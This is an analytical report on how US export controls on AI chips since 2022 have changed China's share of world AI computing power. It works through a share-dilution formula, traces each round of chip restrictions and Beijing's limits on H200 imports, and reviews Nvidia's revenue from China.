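# How quickly chip export controls have changed China's share of AI computing power since 2022

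## The prediction that cutting off new chips would shrink China's share

AI chips are processors specialised for the parallel arithmetic that modern AI models require. American companies, above all Nvidia, design most of them, and one manufacturer, TSMC in Taiwan, makes nearly all the leading ones. In October 2022 the United States restricted sales of the most powerful AI chips to China, and it has revised the rules repeatedly since. Many supporters of the policy expected that China would keep the chips it had while the rest of the world kept installing newer and faster ones, so that after a few years China would have a much smaller share of the world's AI computing power.

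Testing that expectation takes a unit of computing power, and a distinction between what a country has and what it is getting.

### Counting computing power

AI compute is the processing capacity of chips built to train and run AI models. Training means repeatedly adjusting a model's internal numbers until its outputs improve, and inference means running the finished model to answer requests. Both require far more multiplication and addition than one chip can do in useful time, so companies link thousands of chips into a cluster that works as a single machine. Training went from two chips in 2012 to clusters of hundreds of thousands in 2025, according to RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025), a commentary by the researcher Lennart Heim. Inference also needs many chips, because a popular service runs many copies of a model at once. Heim and Huang estimated in the newsletter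 ChinaTalk in January 2025 that AI companies typically use 60 to 80% of their compute to serve models.

The common unit of AI computing power is the H100-equivalent (H100e), named after a chip that Nvidia released in 2022. *AI chip sales*, a database from the research institute Epoch AI, calculates H100e by dividing a chip's peak 8-bit operations per second by the H100's and multiplying by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 can perform about 2.3 times as many 8-bit operations per second as an H100, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100e.

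A count in H100e leaves out memory, communication between chips, and software. A chip sits idle while it waits for data from memory or from neighbouring chips. AI chips therefore carry high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of fast memory mounted beside the processor, which is also the scarcest part in Chinese chip production. *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) relays developers' complaints that the software for the Chinese company Huawei's AI chips is buggy, poorly documented and prone to crashes. A count in H100e overstates the usefulness of those chips, since an hour lost to a crash still counts as capacity. It understates the usefulness of Nvidia's H20, a chip for the Chinese market that is slow at arithmetic but, as Heim and Huang point out, very capable at memory-heavy inference. These omissions can make a significant difference. According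 to Epoch AI's *AI chips* page in November 2026, the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its capacity in 8-bit operations grew 2.6-fold.

The stock is all the AI chips installed at a given moment, measured in H100e, and the flow is what buyers add over a period. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world's cumulative sales above 15 million H100e, which approximates the stock as long as owners have retired few of those chips. As an example of flow, Broadcom shipped Google TPU chips equivalent to 2 million H100e in the third quarter of 2026.

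A country's inflow share is its share of the new chips added worldwide. Suppose a country holds 20 of the world's 100 units and then receives 5 of the next 100. It now has 25 units, but its share of the stock has dropped from 20% to 12.5%.

Compute can also count as Chinese in three ways. Located compute is inside China's borders, owned compute belongs to Chinese companies wherever it is, and accessible compute is everything those companies can use, including chips they rent in data centres abroad (remote access). Chip controls mainly restrict shipments, so they constrain located compute most. If a company can't buy chips in China and rents the same chips abroad instead, China's located compute is lower, but the company can still use the same amount of compute.

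### What the controls restrict

The US rules of October 2022 require a licence to sell China any chip above set levels of processing power and connection speed, and officials told sellers to expect refusal. *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, published that month by Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, explains that the rules cover every buyer in China, including American companies running data centres there, and bind foreign sellers whose products depend on US technology. Companion restrictions cover chip design software, chipmaking machines and parts for those machines. The US government has since tightened the chip limits and, in 2025, partly loosened them. These controls restrict future sales, but chips already running in Chinese data centres kept running, so we should expect a lag between a control taking effect and a measurable fall in China's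 share of AI compute.

### Who made the prediction

Some officials in Washington seem to have expected a quick result. Government sources told Allen they had inferred that Chinese customers would be limited to the V100, an Nvidia chip from 2017. The drop would have been steep and immediate, since the H100 performs about eight times as many 16-bit operations per second, according to specifications listed by Blablová and Rahman. Allen later told a House committee that the same officials had assumed Nvidia would need years to develop a chip specially for China. But Nvidia could modify chips it had already made, and it soon had its first China-specific chips, the A800 and H800, on sale.

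The argument for a slower decline also dates from the start of the controls. In October 2022, CSIS reported that the administration meant to hold its limits constant, so that the "gap in performance will grow over time". That gap affects China's share of computing power because H100 equivalents (H100e) measure chip performance. If the chips China may buy stay at the 2022 level while everyone else's get faster, China's share of new computing power shrinks even if it buys as many chips as before.

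In early 2024, *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) brought together the academic case for controlling compute. It argues that governments can keep chips from a buyer more easily than data, algorithms or trained models, which are easy to copy. A chip is a physical object that only one user can have at a time, and a handful of companies control the main steps in making it. This explains why controls could change how compute is distributed, but not how soon they would.

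Predictions of when the controls would take effect followed the success of DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose models came close to the best American ones in January 2025, at a lower reported cost. Many people took this as proof that the controls had failed. Heim and Huang answered that controls on hardware "operate with a time lag" and hadn't yet had time to take effect. China was still running data centres from before the restrictions, with tens of thousands of chips, while American companies were building for hundreds of thousands. They wrote that the real test would come when the Chinese centres needed upgrading or expansion. An Atlantic Council analysis reported the same view from people who study Chinese AI and put the delay at "a couple of years". The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that favours the controls, added that they were meant to limit China's total resources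 more than to stop any single project.

Dario Amodei made the boldest version of the claim in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. He runs Anthropic, an American AI company that competes with Chinese developers, so he isn't disinterested. DeepSeek reportedly had 50,000 chips of the H100's generation, which Amodei guessed was within a factor of two or three of what the main American companies had. He expected the gap "to grow greatly on the next generation of clusters" because of the controls. His test was whether China could get millions of chips by 2026 or 2027, which is an absolute number, not a share. China could get that many and still lose share if the rest of the world installed tens of millions.

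A few months later, RAND emphasized China's total compute. Heim compared compute to factory equipment, since a firm with few production lines can still make one flagship product but can't make many products or sell them widely. On this view, China's total compute is a much better measure of whether the controls are working than an excellent Chinese model, which is weak evidence either way.

Together, these statements imply a testable prediction. If China's share of new computing power falls below its share of the existing stock, its share of the stock will fall markedly within two to four years. Some fall follows arithmetically, but the prediction could be wrong about its size or timing. A marked fall has to be larger than the error in the estimates. The two-year figure comes from the Atlantic Council, and four years is about how long a leading chip design stays in use for the largest models,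 according to an Epoch AI estimate.

Whether the four years have passed depends on the start date. Heim and Huang dated real restrictions on chips from October 2023, when Washington closed the gap that had let the H800 through. The four years ended in October 2026 if counted from the first rules, issued in October 2022, but last until October 2027 if counted from the second. It is uncomfortable that the forecast's supporters spelled out the delay and moved the start date more than two years after the policy began. But they had a fair reason, since the H800 did about as well as an H100 for DeepSeek's purposes, so the first rules hadn't cut off much.

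A fall in China's share would not show that the controls caused it, either. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* describes the controls as half of a strategy in which the United States restricts China's supply while building up its own and its partners'. China's share could fall because American companies bought large numbers of chips.

### What others expected instead

The outcome was uncertain in 2022. Sheehan (2022), in *Biden's Unprecedented Semiconductor Bet*, called the policy a bet within three weeks of its announcement. Those who doubted it had different reasons.

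Some thought that stockpiles and leaks would weaken the effect of the cutoff. Even CSIS, which broadly favoured the controls, warned that China had been buying chipmaking machines far beyond its immediate needs. It also pointed out that the rules did not apply to Chinese-owned companies operating in countries such as India. Chinese cloud companies could order 10% more chips than they needed at dozens of foreign data centres and smuggle the surplus home. By February 2023, Welch and Schneider (2023) were asking in *Compute and the Future of US-China Relations* about a leak that involves no smuggling, the use of advanced chips through cloud services. Amodei argued that smuggling is difficult at large scale, because a billion dollars of trade can stay hidden but ten billion hardly can, and a million chips may be hard to move physically. That argument is reasonable for shipments but does not apply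 to rental, where no chip crosses a border. American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips* (2026) adds a historical reason for doubt, which is that Western export controls during the Cold War delayed their targets but did not keep the technology from them.

Others expected Chinese substitutes to fill the gap. In September 2022, when only the ban on selling chips was public, critics argued that Chinese chip designers had too few customers to match Nvidia and couldn't win more without matching it. A ban would break this cycle by sending Nvidia's revenue to them. CSIS, which cites an estimate that Nvidia had 95% of AI chip sales in China, called this reasoning sound, but replied that the October rules also cut off the software and machines that Chinese designers would need. The dispute is therefore about whether Chinese factories could turn new demand into large numbers of good chips.

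Some prominent people think Chinese chipmakers can catch up. Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, told President Xi Jinping in February 2025 that he was leading a network of more than 2,000 companies towards self-sufficiency of over 70% across the semiconductor supply chain by 2028, according to CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said that China is "right behind us", though he also lobbied for permission to sell there. Blablová and Rahman, who quote Huang, disagree. They accept that Chinese chips have been closing the gap on paper, but expect poor manufacturing yields and weak software to keep China at least one generation behind.

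Another view was that compute would matter less than efficiency. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) argued that the controls might even be speeding up China's progress, because scarcity was teaching Chinese engineers to do more with less. Heim and Huang replied that a better method lets a developer with less compute reach a given capability, but also lets one with more compute go further, so efficiency multiplies whatever compute each side has. This disagreement is about how much a share of compute matters, so China's share could still collapse even if Brookings is entirely correct.

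### Four premises

Legal imports, leaked chips and Chinese-made chips add up to China's inflow, and it is the sum that has to fall short. A country can lose nearly all its legal imports and keep its share if the other sources grow enough. For the prediction to come true on time, four things have to hold:

1. The stock turns over fast. Old chips don't have to break, but new ones have to outnumber them quickly. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* finds that the computing capacity added each quarter has doubled about every nine months since 2024. It also finds a median of 3.9 years between a leading chip's release and the last frontier model trained on it.
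2. Legal inflow fell. The relevant fall is in H100e as a share of the world's new compute, so a large number of China-specific chips could keep this premise from holding even with the best chips banned.
3. Leaks did not replace it. For located compute the leak that counts is smuggling. For accessible compute, remote access counts as well, and the premise could hold for one and fail for the other.
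4. Domestic chips did not replace it. These are chips that Chinese companies design, and some contain foreign-made parts. That complicates the test, because a chip with a processor from TSMC or memory from South Korea adds to China's stock today without showing that China could make the next one alone.

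## How fast a share should fall when new supply is cut

How quickly a country's share of AI compute falls after a cutoff depends mainly on how fast the world's stock is growing and what fraction of new chips the country still gets. The chips it already has matter less, because they soon become a small part of the total when the world's stock is growing fast.

### The formula

Suppose the world's stock grows by a factor G each year, so that 100 units become 100 × Gᵗ after t years. A country starts with a share s₀ of the stock and receives a constant share f of everything added afterwards, and nobody retires any chips. After t years the world has added 100 × Gᵗ − 100 units. The country has its original 100 × s₀ units plus a fraction f of those additions. Dividing its holdings by the world's gives its share:

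s(t) = f + (s₀ − f) / Gᵗ

The share starts at s₀ and moves towards f. The gap between the share and f halves each time the world stock doubles.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) makes a more common argument, that a cutoff works because chips go out of date within years or even months, so a company that can't buy new ones can't compete at the frontier. That may well be true, but the share falls in the formula even though it assumes that every old chip works as well as on the day it arrived.

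### How fast the world's stock is growing

Newly added capacity has doubled every nine months since 2024, or grown about 2.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI's October 2026 estimate. It grew faster in 2023, roughly sixfold, as companies rushed to buy H100s after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. Growth in Nvidia's sales also slowed. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's AI chips added about 74,000 H100e in the third quarter of 2022, 343,000 in the third quarter of 2023 and 832,000 in the third quarter of 2024.

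These are growth rates of the flow (annual additions), while G is the growth rate of the stock. The two converge when the flow grows steadily, because each year's additions outweigh all the earlier ones. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the stock tripled in 2025, to about 20 million H100e sold. If the stock was 1 unit at the start of 2025, that year added 2 units. If additions then grow 2.5-fold a year, 2026 adds 5 units and 2027 adds 12.5, taking the stock from 3 to 8 to 20.5. The stock grows 2.7-fold and then 2.6-fold, so 2.5 is a slightly cautious value for G.

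Other estimates are similar. Epoch AI estimated that Nvidia's total installed computing power had grown 2.3-fold a year since 2019, and a later estimate covering all the major chip designers was 3.3-fold a year since 2022. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) used a dataset of about 500 machines and found that the performance of the leading ones grew 2.5-fold a year from 2019 to 2025. This measures the biggest machines rather than the whole stock, but the two are unlikely to have grown at very different rates for six years.

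Pilz and colleagues also split this growth into two roughly equal parts. The number of chips in a leading machine grew 1.6-fold a year, and so did the performance of each chip. The gains per chip compound quickly. Epoch AI calculates that Nvidia's GB300 delivers roughly 200 times the performance of its P100 from 2016, at about 5.5 times the price. A buyer limited to one generation of chips would therefore have to buy 2.5 times as many each year as the year before to keep up, while other buyers would need only 1.6 times as many.

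Growth is less certain to continue at this pace. The largest cloud companies have been raising their spending by about 70% a year, and chips have become about 30% more cost-effective a year. Together, these trends suggest that the world's capacity will grow two- to threefold in 2026. But spending on AI is already approaching $1 trillion a year, and Epoch AI sees no guarantee of rapid growth after 2026.

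### A worked example

Suppose a country has 20% of the world's stock and its share of new chips immediately drops to 5%. With G at 2.5, a world stock of 100 units grows to 250 after one year. The country gets 7.5 of the 150 new units, which brings it from 20 units to 27.5, or 11% of the total. Its share falls to 7.4% after two years and 6.0% after three.

After three years the country has 93 units of compute, more than four times what it started with. Its share has still fallen by more than two-thirds, because the world's stock has grown almost sixteenfold over the same period.

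The result depends heavily on the growth rate, as the same example shows at other values of G:

| Growth of the world stock | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling every two years (G = 1.41) | 15.6% | 12.5% | 10.3% |
| 2.3-fold a year | 11.5% | 7.8% | 6.2% |
| 2.5-fold a year | 11.0% | 7.4% | 6.0% |
| 3.3-fold a year | 9.5% | 6.4% | 5.4% |

All three published growth rates lead to nearly the same share after three years. If the stock doubled only every two years, though, 35% of the original gap would remain at that point, and the country would have 10.3% of the world's compute. The predicted effect of export controls therefore also depends on an investment boom. In an industry growing at a typical rate, a cutoff of this size would take a decade to have its full effect.

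Nvidia's own products went through this kind of dilution. Epoch AI estimates that the Ampere generation, which includes the A100, made up 86% of the computing power of all Nvidia's AI chips in early 2023 and 21% by late 2024. Ampere capacity hardly changed in that time because Nvidia had nearly stopped selling those chips, but the capacity of all its AI chips quadrupled, and the newer Hopper generation's share rose from 3% to 77%. With an inflow share of zero, the formula gives 86 / 4, or about 21.5%. A country that had owned only Ampere chips and bought nothing more would have lost three-quarters of its share in under two years.

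### Adding retirement

Chips do eventually fail, or stop being worth their electricity. Let d be the fraction of the stock that owners retire per year, at the same rate everywhere, and let g be the continuous growth rate of the stock, which is the natural logarithm of G (0.92 when G is 2.5). For the stock to grow at rate g despite the losses, the world has to add g + d new units a year for every unit it has. The country gets a fraction f of these and loses a fraction d of its own chips. Its share then changes at the rate

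ds/dt = (g + d)(f − s)

Retirement speeds up the fall. Everyone has to replace old chips, and the country gets only its reduced share of the replacements.

Sources disagree on the value of d. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) puts the typical lifespan of an Nvidia AI chip at three to six years. SpaceDaily quotes critics who think two or three years is realistic, while Nvidia defends four to six. It also mentions a Meta study with an annual failure rate of 9%. In the worked example, a d of 9% lowers the share after one year from 11% to 10.5%. A d of one-third, equivalent to an average life of three years, lowers it to 9.3%.

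Even that overstates the effect, since chips tend to be retired when they are old, and few chips are old. With 2.5-fold annual growth, chips sold more than three years ago make up only about 6% of everything ever sold. Epoch AI leaves retirement out of its totals for this reason. But the controlled country's stock is older on average once new supply stops, so it would lose chips faster than other countries if it retired them at the same age.

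### When the cut comes in stages

The worked example assumes that a country's share of new chips drops on a single day, but governments often tighten export controls in rounds. In a hypothetical case with several rounds, the share stays at 20% for the first year after a control is announced, falls to 10% for the next 18 months, and then falls to 5% for another 20 months. These percentages are invented to show the arithmetic and are not estimates of what China received.

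If G is 2.5 and no chips are retired, the country still has 20% of the world's stock after the first year, because it received 20% of the new chips. This would be true at any speed of turnover. The country's share then falls to 12.5% at the end of the second stage and 6.6% at the end of the third, 50 months after the announcement.

In the staged case, the country's share takes about 35 months to halve, to 10%. Slow turnover accounts for about 14 of those months, which is how long halving would have taken if the inflow share had dropped to 5% on the first day. The other 21 come entirely from the late cuts in inflow. Someone who dated the policy from its announcement would conclude that controls take three years to work, when the controls that reduced supply worked much faster. If the stock doubled only every two years, turnover would be the main cause of delay, because the share would take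 38 months to halve even with the full cut on the first day.

A forecast that includes a "time lag" is hard to judge unless the forecaster says what causes the lag. Chips already installed keep China's share up for about a year, so a longer delay means new chips kept arriving.

### Where the assumptions could fail

A country that expects a ban can stockpile chips before it takes effect, which raises s₀ and delays the fall in its share. If the country in the worked example raised its share from 20% to 25% just before the cutoff, it would be back at 20% in under four months and then follow the same path with that delay. Doubling its share to 40% would require acquiring a fifth of all the AI chips in the world, and would gain it only 11 months. Stockpiling can still be worthwhile for a company that needs chips for its next model, but it has little effect on a country's share.

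There is only weak evidence on whether Chinese buyers rushed to buy chips before the October 2023 ban. In Epoch AI's estimates, combined sales of the A800 and H800 rose by 62% between the second and third quarters of 2023, to about 66,000 H100e, and then fell by about two-thirds. But sales of all Nvidia and Google AI chips grew by 61% over the same two quarters, so the rise may not reflect a rush. The estimates may also be too coarse to show one, since You and colleagues assign the A800 and H800 roughly 20% of Nvidia's AI revenue for the whole period up to the ban.

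The controlled country is also likely to keep its old chips longer than others do, because a chip that an American company would replace to save electricity is still worth running where no replacement is on sale. The public argument about chip lifespans is mostly about accounting, which doesn't determine how long chips stay in use. The investor Michael Burry, for example, estimated that big technology companies would understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028, according to Fortune (2025), but a chip with no book value can still run models. Nvidia replied that older chips find buyers who use them for inference and other computing, according to Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* (2025), so chips may stay in service for a long time outside China as well.

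Keeping old chips in use longer can help the country's share in the first year or two, but after that there are too few of them to matter. Even if the country kept every chip, and the rest of the world within three years scrapped every chip it had on the day of the cutoff, the country's share after three years would be 6.3% instead of 6.0%, given the same purchases as in the worked example.

Chips also take time to install. Epoch AI estimates that of the 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025, about 16 million were running if installation takes one quarter, and about 12 million if it takes two. A country whose supply stops will keep installing chips it has already received, so its share of working compute should start to fall three to six months after its share of sales does.

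Using rated speed is a more serious weakness, because it ignores memory and software. The formula works in any unit if G, s₀ and f all use the same one, but changing the unit can change all three values. If the unit were capacity for running AI agents, which grows 4.6-fold a year, and the country in the example still received 5% of new capacity, its share would fall to 8.3% after one year instead of 11%.

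A country might receive more or less useful computing power than a count in H100e suggests. An H20 counts as only 0.15 H100e. If it did half as much work as an H100 on some memory-heavy inference task, the count would understate its contribution to that task more than threefold. For chips with unreliable software, the count would overstate their contribution. A better measure of useful work could therefore change both the level at which a country's share settles and the time it takes to get there. None of the other assumptions has a lasting effect.

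### What would refute the prediction

The formula is an accounting identity, so no data could refute it, but the prediction can be wrong because it depends on claims about the formula's inputs.

The forecast that China's share will fall markedly within two to four years assumes in part that the world's stock of AI computing power will keep growing fast. If spending on AI collapsed and the stock took two years to double, China's share would fall slowly even under a strict cutoff, and the forecast would probably be wrong.

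The other claim is that China's total inflow share fell. Anyone with a trustworthy estimate of the stock can check this by running the formula backwards:

f = (s − s₀ / Gᵗ) / (1 − 1 / Gᵗ)

After three years of fast growth, a country's share of the world's stock almost entirely reflects its share of recent new supply. Suppose a survey of data centres found that the country in the worked example still had 15% of the stock three years after the cutoff. Its share of new supply over that time would have averaged 14.7%, nearly three times the assumed 5%. If recorded sales accounted for only 5% of the world's new supply, the rest of the country's share must have come from smugglers or domestic factories, unless one of the estimates was wrong.

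Errors in the estimates limit how early such a test can work. Most of Epoch AI's 90% ranges for chip sales run from about two-thirds of the estimate to 1.5 times it, and estimates of national shares are unlikely to be more precise. A true share of 20% could therefore be measured as anything from 13% to 30%. The example's share after one year, 11%, could be measured as 7% to 17%, so the ranges overlap and a real fall might not show. After two years the true share is 7.4% and its range is 5% to 11%, which no longer overlaps with the first. A measured share that had barely moved would therefore be weak evidence against a deep cut in total supply after one year, but strong evidence after two.

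## What each round of controls stopped and what still arrived legally

The first two rounds of controls changed which chips China could buy more than how much computing power it bought. Each time, Washington banned the best Nvidia chips on sale in China, and Nvidia designed a weaker one that met the new limits. In April 2025, Washington restricted the H20, one of these weaker chips, and Nvidia had nothing comparable to replace it. In 2026 the United States began approving sales of a stronger chip, the H200, but the Chinese government kept most of the approved chips out.

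The most detailed counts come from ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, published in April 2026 and based largely on Epoch AI's sales estimates:

| Period | Chip | Bought by China | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 to October 2022 | Nvidia A100 | 198,000 | 62,000 |
| October 2022 to October 2023 | Nvidia A800 | 121,000 | 38,000 |
| October 2022 to October 2023 | Nvidia H800 | 116,000 | 116,000 |
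| October 2023 to April 2025 | Nvidia H20 | 1,495,000 | 224,000 |
| October 2023 to April 2025 | AMD MI308X | 32,500 | 21,500 |

A few thousand older AMD chips bring the total to just over 460,000 H100e, with a 90% range of 395,000 to 570,000. ChinaTalk considers this number more reliable than its estimates of smuggled, rented or Chinese-made compute, because the sellers are public companies that report their revenue. The A100 figure is the least certain because Nvidia sold that chip worldwide, so the number that went to China is a guess. Nvidia made the later chips only for China.

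### The A800 and H800, October 2022 to October 2023

The A100 and H100 exceeded the October 2022 limits on both processing power and connection speed. Nvidia lowered the connection speed, left the processing power nearly unchanged, and sold the modified chips as the A800 and H800. A slower connection matters most in training, when thousands of chips must wait for one another's results, but it makes little difference to a job that fits on a few chips. ChinaTalk describes both products as barely downgraded and blames the design of the rules.

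China's legal purchases per year rose roughly fivefold after the controls. Chinese buyers acquired about 155,000 H100e of A800s and H800s in a year, compared with about 63,000 H100e of American chips in the two years or so before the controls. Demand for AI chips was growing rapidly everywhere in 2023, so the controls didn't cause the increase, and China might well have bought more without them.

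### The H20, October 2023 to April 2025

A year later Washington set much stricter limits on arithmetic speed, which barred the A800 and H800. It also extended the restrictions to countries in the Middle East and to the overseas operations of companies headquartered in China, according to Business Standard's *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips*. Nvidia responded with the H20, which has about 15% of the H200's arithmetic speed but unusually fast memory. The new rules did not limit memory speed.

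Fast memory is valuable because a language model produces text one small piece at a time, and for each piece the chip has to read a large part of the model's stored numbers from memory. The chip does only a few calculations with each number, so if its arithmetic is fast but its memory is slower, it spends much of that time waiting and the extra arithmetic speed is partly wasted.

Arithmetic matters more for training, reading long prompts, and serving many users at once. A model can process many words of a prompt together, and a chip serving many users can reuse each number it fetches for several of them. The H20 is weak at these jobs, and its low H100e count reflects its performance on them fairly well.

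ChinaTalk considers the H20 arguably more powerful than an H100 for serving models. If each H20 only matched an H100 at this work, China's 1.5 million H20s would equal 1.5 million H100s, nearly seven times their official count in H100 equivalents. So the October 2023 rules limited China's ability to train models on legally purchased chips much more than its ability to run them.

The Biden administration's last rule, in January 2025, would have required licences for AI chips worldwide. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. That decision affected chips in other countries, but China was already subject to its own restrictions.

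### The year without a replacement

In April 2025 the US government required a licence for the H20, and legal sales stopped. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for H20 inventory and purchase commitments it could no longer use.

Washington granted some licences that August, but American permission was no longer enough to produce many sales. On Nvidia's next quarterly earnings call, finance chief Colette Kress put H20 sales at about $50 million, according to Asianet Newsable's *Can Nvidia Really Reboot China Sales With Its H200 Export Pivot?*. The article also mentions recurring local reports that Beijing had asked state enterprises and government bodies to avoid Nvidia chips, citing security concerns. Those reports are second-hand, and the licences covered only certain customers, so it is unclear how much of the shortfall was Beijing's doing.

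In mid-2025 Nvidia launched the RTX 6000D, with capabilities reduced to fit the US limits so that Chinese companies could buy it without a licence. Major Chinese technology companies showed little interest. The Indian Express' *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over $35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders*, a Reuters report, says buyers thought the chip too expensive for what it could do and hoped Washington would allow sales of more powerful Nvidia chips. Some of the fall in legal imports in 2025 was therefore the buyers' choice. ChinaTalk's total does not list the RTX 6000D, so that total may be slightly low.

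### The H200 in 2026

The buyers who waited were partly right, because in December 2025 President Trump said that approved Chinese customers could buy the H200, which counts as about one H100e, or nearly seven H20s. According to Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*, the aim in Washington was to slow China's push for its own chips by selling it older American ones, while still withholding Nvidia's newer Blackwell and Rubin data-centre chips.

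Under the formal rule, which followed in January 2026, the US government reviews export applications for the H200, AMD's MI325X and similar chips case by case instead of presuming it will refuse them. Financial Express lists the main conditions. Shipments to China and Macau may not exceed 50% of the quantity shipped to American customers for domestic use, and sales may not take production capacity away from those customers. Chinese buyers must follow screening procedures, and an independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so chips bound for China first go to the United States, where the government collects a 25% tariff on them.

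In November 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) disclosed that, from December 2025 to May 2026, companies applied to sell 3.4 million chips and the US government approved more than 879,000. If each approved chip counts as about one H100e, the government approved nearly twice as much computing power in those six months as China had legally bought from American companies since 2020.

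Few of those chips arrived at first. By May, about ten Chinese companies had clearance to buy H200s but none had received any, according to Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China*. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls at the Commerce Department, told the committee that shipments had begun but were very few. Li (2026) reached the same conclusion that month in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*. The licensing documents list several large approved orders as "not shipped", according to Hindustan Times' *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China*.

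Deliveries picked up in August, when ByteDance and Tencent received their first H200s. Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries* adds that most licensed chips had to stay in Hong Kong, which lacked the electricity to run them. Nvidia then reported $2.4 billion of licensed sales to China in the quarter ending 25 October. That figure covers all licensed Hopper products, and Nvidia hasn't said how much came from H200s.

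In early November, Reuters reported that about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports. One source in the report, which CNA carried as *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, said several major internet companies had each obtained about 10,000. Small additional quantities had come through intermediaries and indirect routes.

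The size of that stockpile is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's sales. If the whole $2.4 billion had paid for 600,000 H200s, each would have cost $4,000, but Nvidia's much weaker RTX PRO 5500 workstation card sells for about $11,400. Nvidia may have recorded some of the sales in another quarter or still owned many of the chips, or Reuters' two unnamed sources may have overstated the number. If each H200 cost more than $11,400, $2.4 billion would buy at most about 210,000 of them. If some of the money paid for H20s, the total in H100e would probably be lower still.

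On 17 November, Kress, by then Nvidia's interim chief executive, told analysts that the company was no longer shipping licensed Hopper products to China. Washington had announced tighter rules on overseas data centres that serve Chinese companies the day before. According to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*, Kress gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent. Her statement is stronger evidence of a halt than Nvidia's forecast, which also left out these sales. The forecast means little alone because in August Nvidia had assumed no revenue from data-centre processors in China for the coming quarter, and then it sold $2.4 billion of Hopper products there.

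Access to Nvidia chips inside China remained uncertain as of 25 November, according to The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang is back*. The RTX PRO 5500 was among the most powerful chips that Chinese buyers, who want it mainly for inference, could still order without a special licence. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than 3 million of them, but one source told Reuters that Nvidia might fill only 5 to 10% of those orders. Nvidia expects to begin commercial deliveries in the first quarter of 2027, so these cards add only a few early samples to China's legal supply in 2026.

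### What Washington blocked and what Beijing blocked

Until the summer of 2025, the restrictions that mattered were American. Washington barred the A100 and H100, then the A800 and H800, and then restricted the H20. It never granted Nvidia's request to sell advanced Blackwell chips to China, and it still bars data-centre models such as the B300. In late 2026, Chinese companies could not legally buy the best hardware in China, regardless of Beijing's decisions.

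The H200 is different because each government blocked part of the supply. Sellers applied to ship 3.4 million chips, and by the end of May Washington had approved about a quarter of them. Washington blocked at most the other 2.5 million, since some applications may still have been under review and companies may have asked for more than they expected to sell.

Beijing then held back most of the chips that Washington had approved. In December 2025, Chinese officials had begun asking Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent about their needs, and considered tying imports to purchases of Chinese processors. In July 2026, officials told companies that they could buy limited numbers of H200s for training, according to a report in The Information that Reuters later cited. Total approvals might come to fewer than 200,000 chips, and Beijing wanted companies to use Chinese processors for inference where possible.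 James (2026) reported in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that Beijing was deciding imports case by case by August.

These numbers look small next to the rest of the world's purchases. The world added about 13 million H100e in 2025, based on Epoch AI's estimate that the stock tripled to 20 million. If additions grow 2.5-fold again, 2026 will add about 33 million. All 3.4 million chips in the applications would be about 10% of that, the 879,000 that Washington approved under 3%, and the 600,000 reportedly waiting in Hong Kong just under 2%. Several companies with 10,000 chips each would together have a few tens of thousands, or about 0.1%.

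Beijing's refusal was therefore decisive for the H200s that Washington had already approved, but letting all of them in would not have restored China to a large share of the world's new compute. The refusal is also connected to American policy. Beijing says little in public about its reasons, but Reuters attributes the limits to reluctance to rely more on US technology, and three rounds of American bans gave it good reason to be reluctant. An Nvidia spokesperson blamed both outdated American controls and China's own limits on imports.

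The public record does not show that either government caused Nvidia's halt in November. Washington had issued the licences and did not announce that it was withdrawing them, and Beijing was still admitting some chips.

### Nvidia's revenue from China

Measuring by revenue gives a different picture from measuring by computing power. Nvidia's *Segment Information*, from its annual report for the year to January 2026, assigns revenue by the location of customers' headquarters. Asianet Newsable gives earlier percentages on Nvidia's previous basis. Nvidia's financial year ends in late January, so its fiscal 2025 is roughly calendar 2024.

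| Fiscal year | China revenue, by headquarters | Share of total | Share on the older basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | | | 26% |
| 2023 | | | 21.5% |
| 2024 | $12.3 billion | 20% | 17% |
| 2025 | $25.0 billion | 19% | 13% |
| 2026 | $19.7 billion | 9% | 7.6% (first nine months) |

Nvidia's revenue from Chinese customers doubled in fiscal 2025, when the H20 was the main AI chip they could legally import. It fell by 21% the next year, while Nvidia's total revenue grew by 65%. In the quarter to October 2026, licensed Hopper sales of $2.4 billion were about 2% of Nvidia's revenue, not counting anything else Chinese customers bought.

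These percentages include gaming cards and other products, so they do not measure AI compute. Counting by headquarters also includes chips that Chinese companies bought for data centres abroad. China's figure is about $2 billion higher under this method than under the older one in fiscal 2024, and about $8 billion higher in fiscal 2025. The growing difference suggests that Chinese companies were buying more equipment for use outside China, though the accounts do not show where any of it went.

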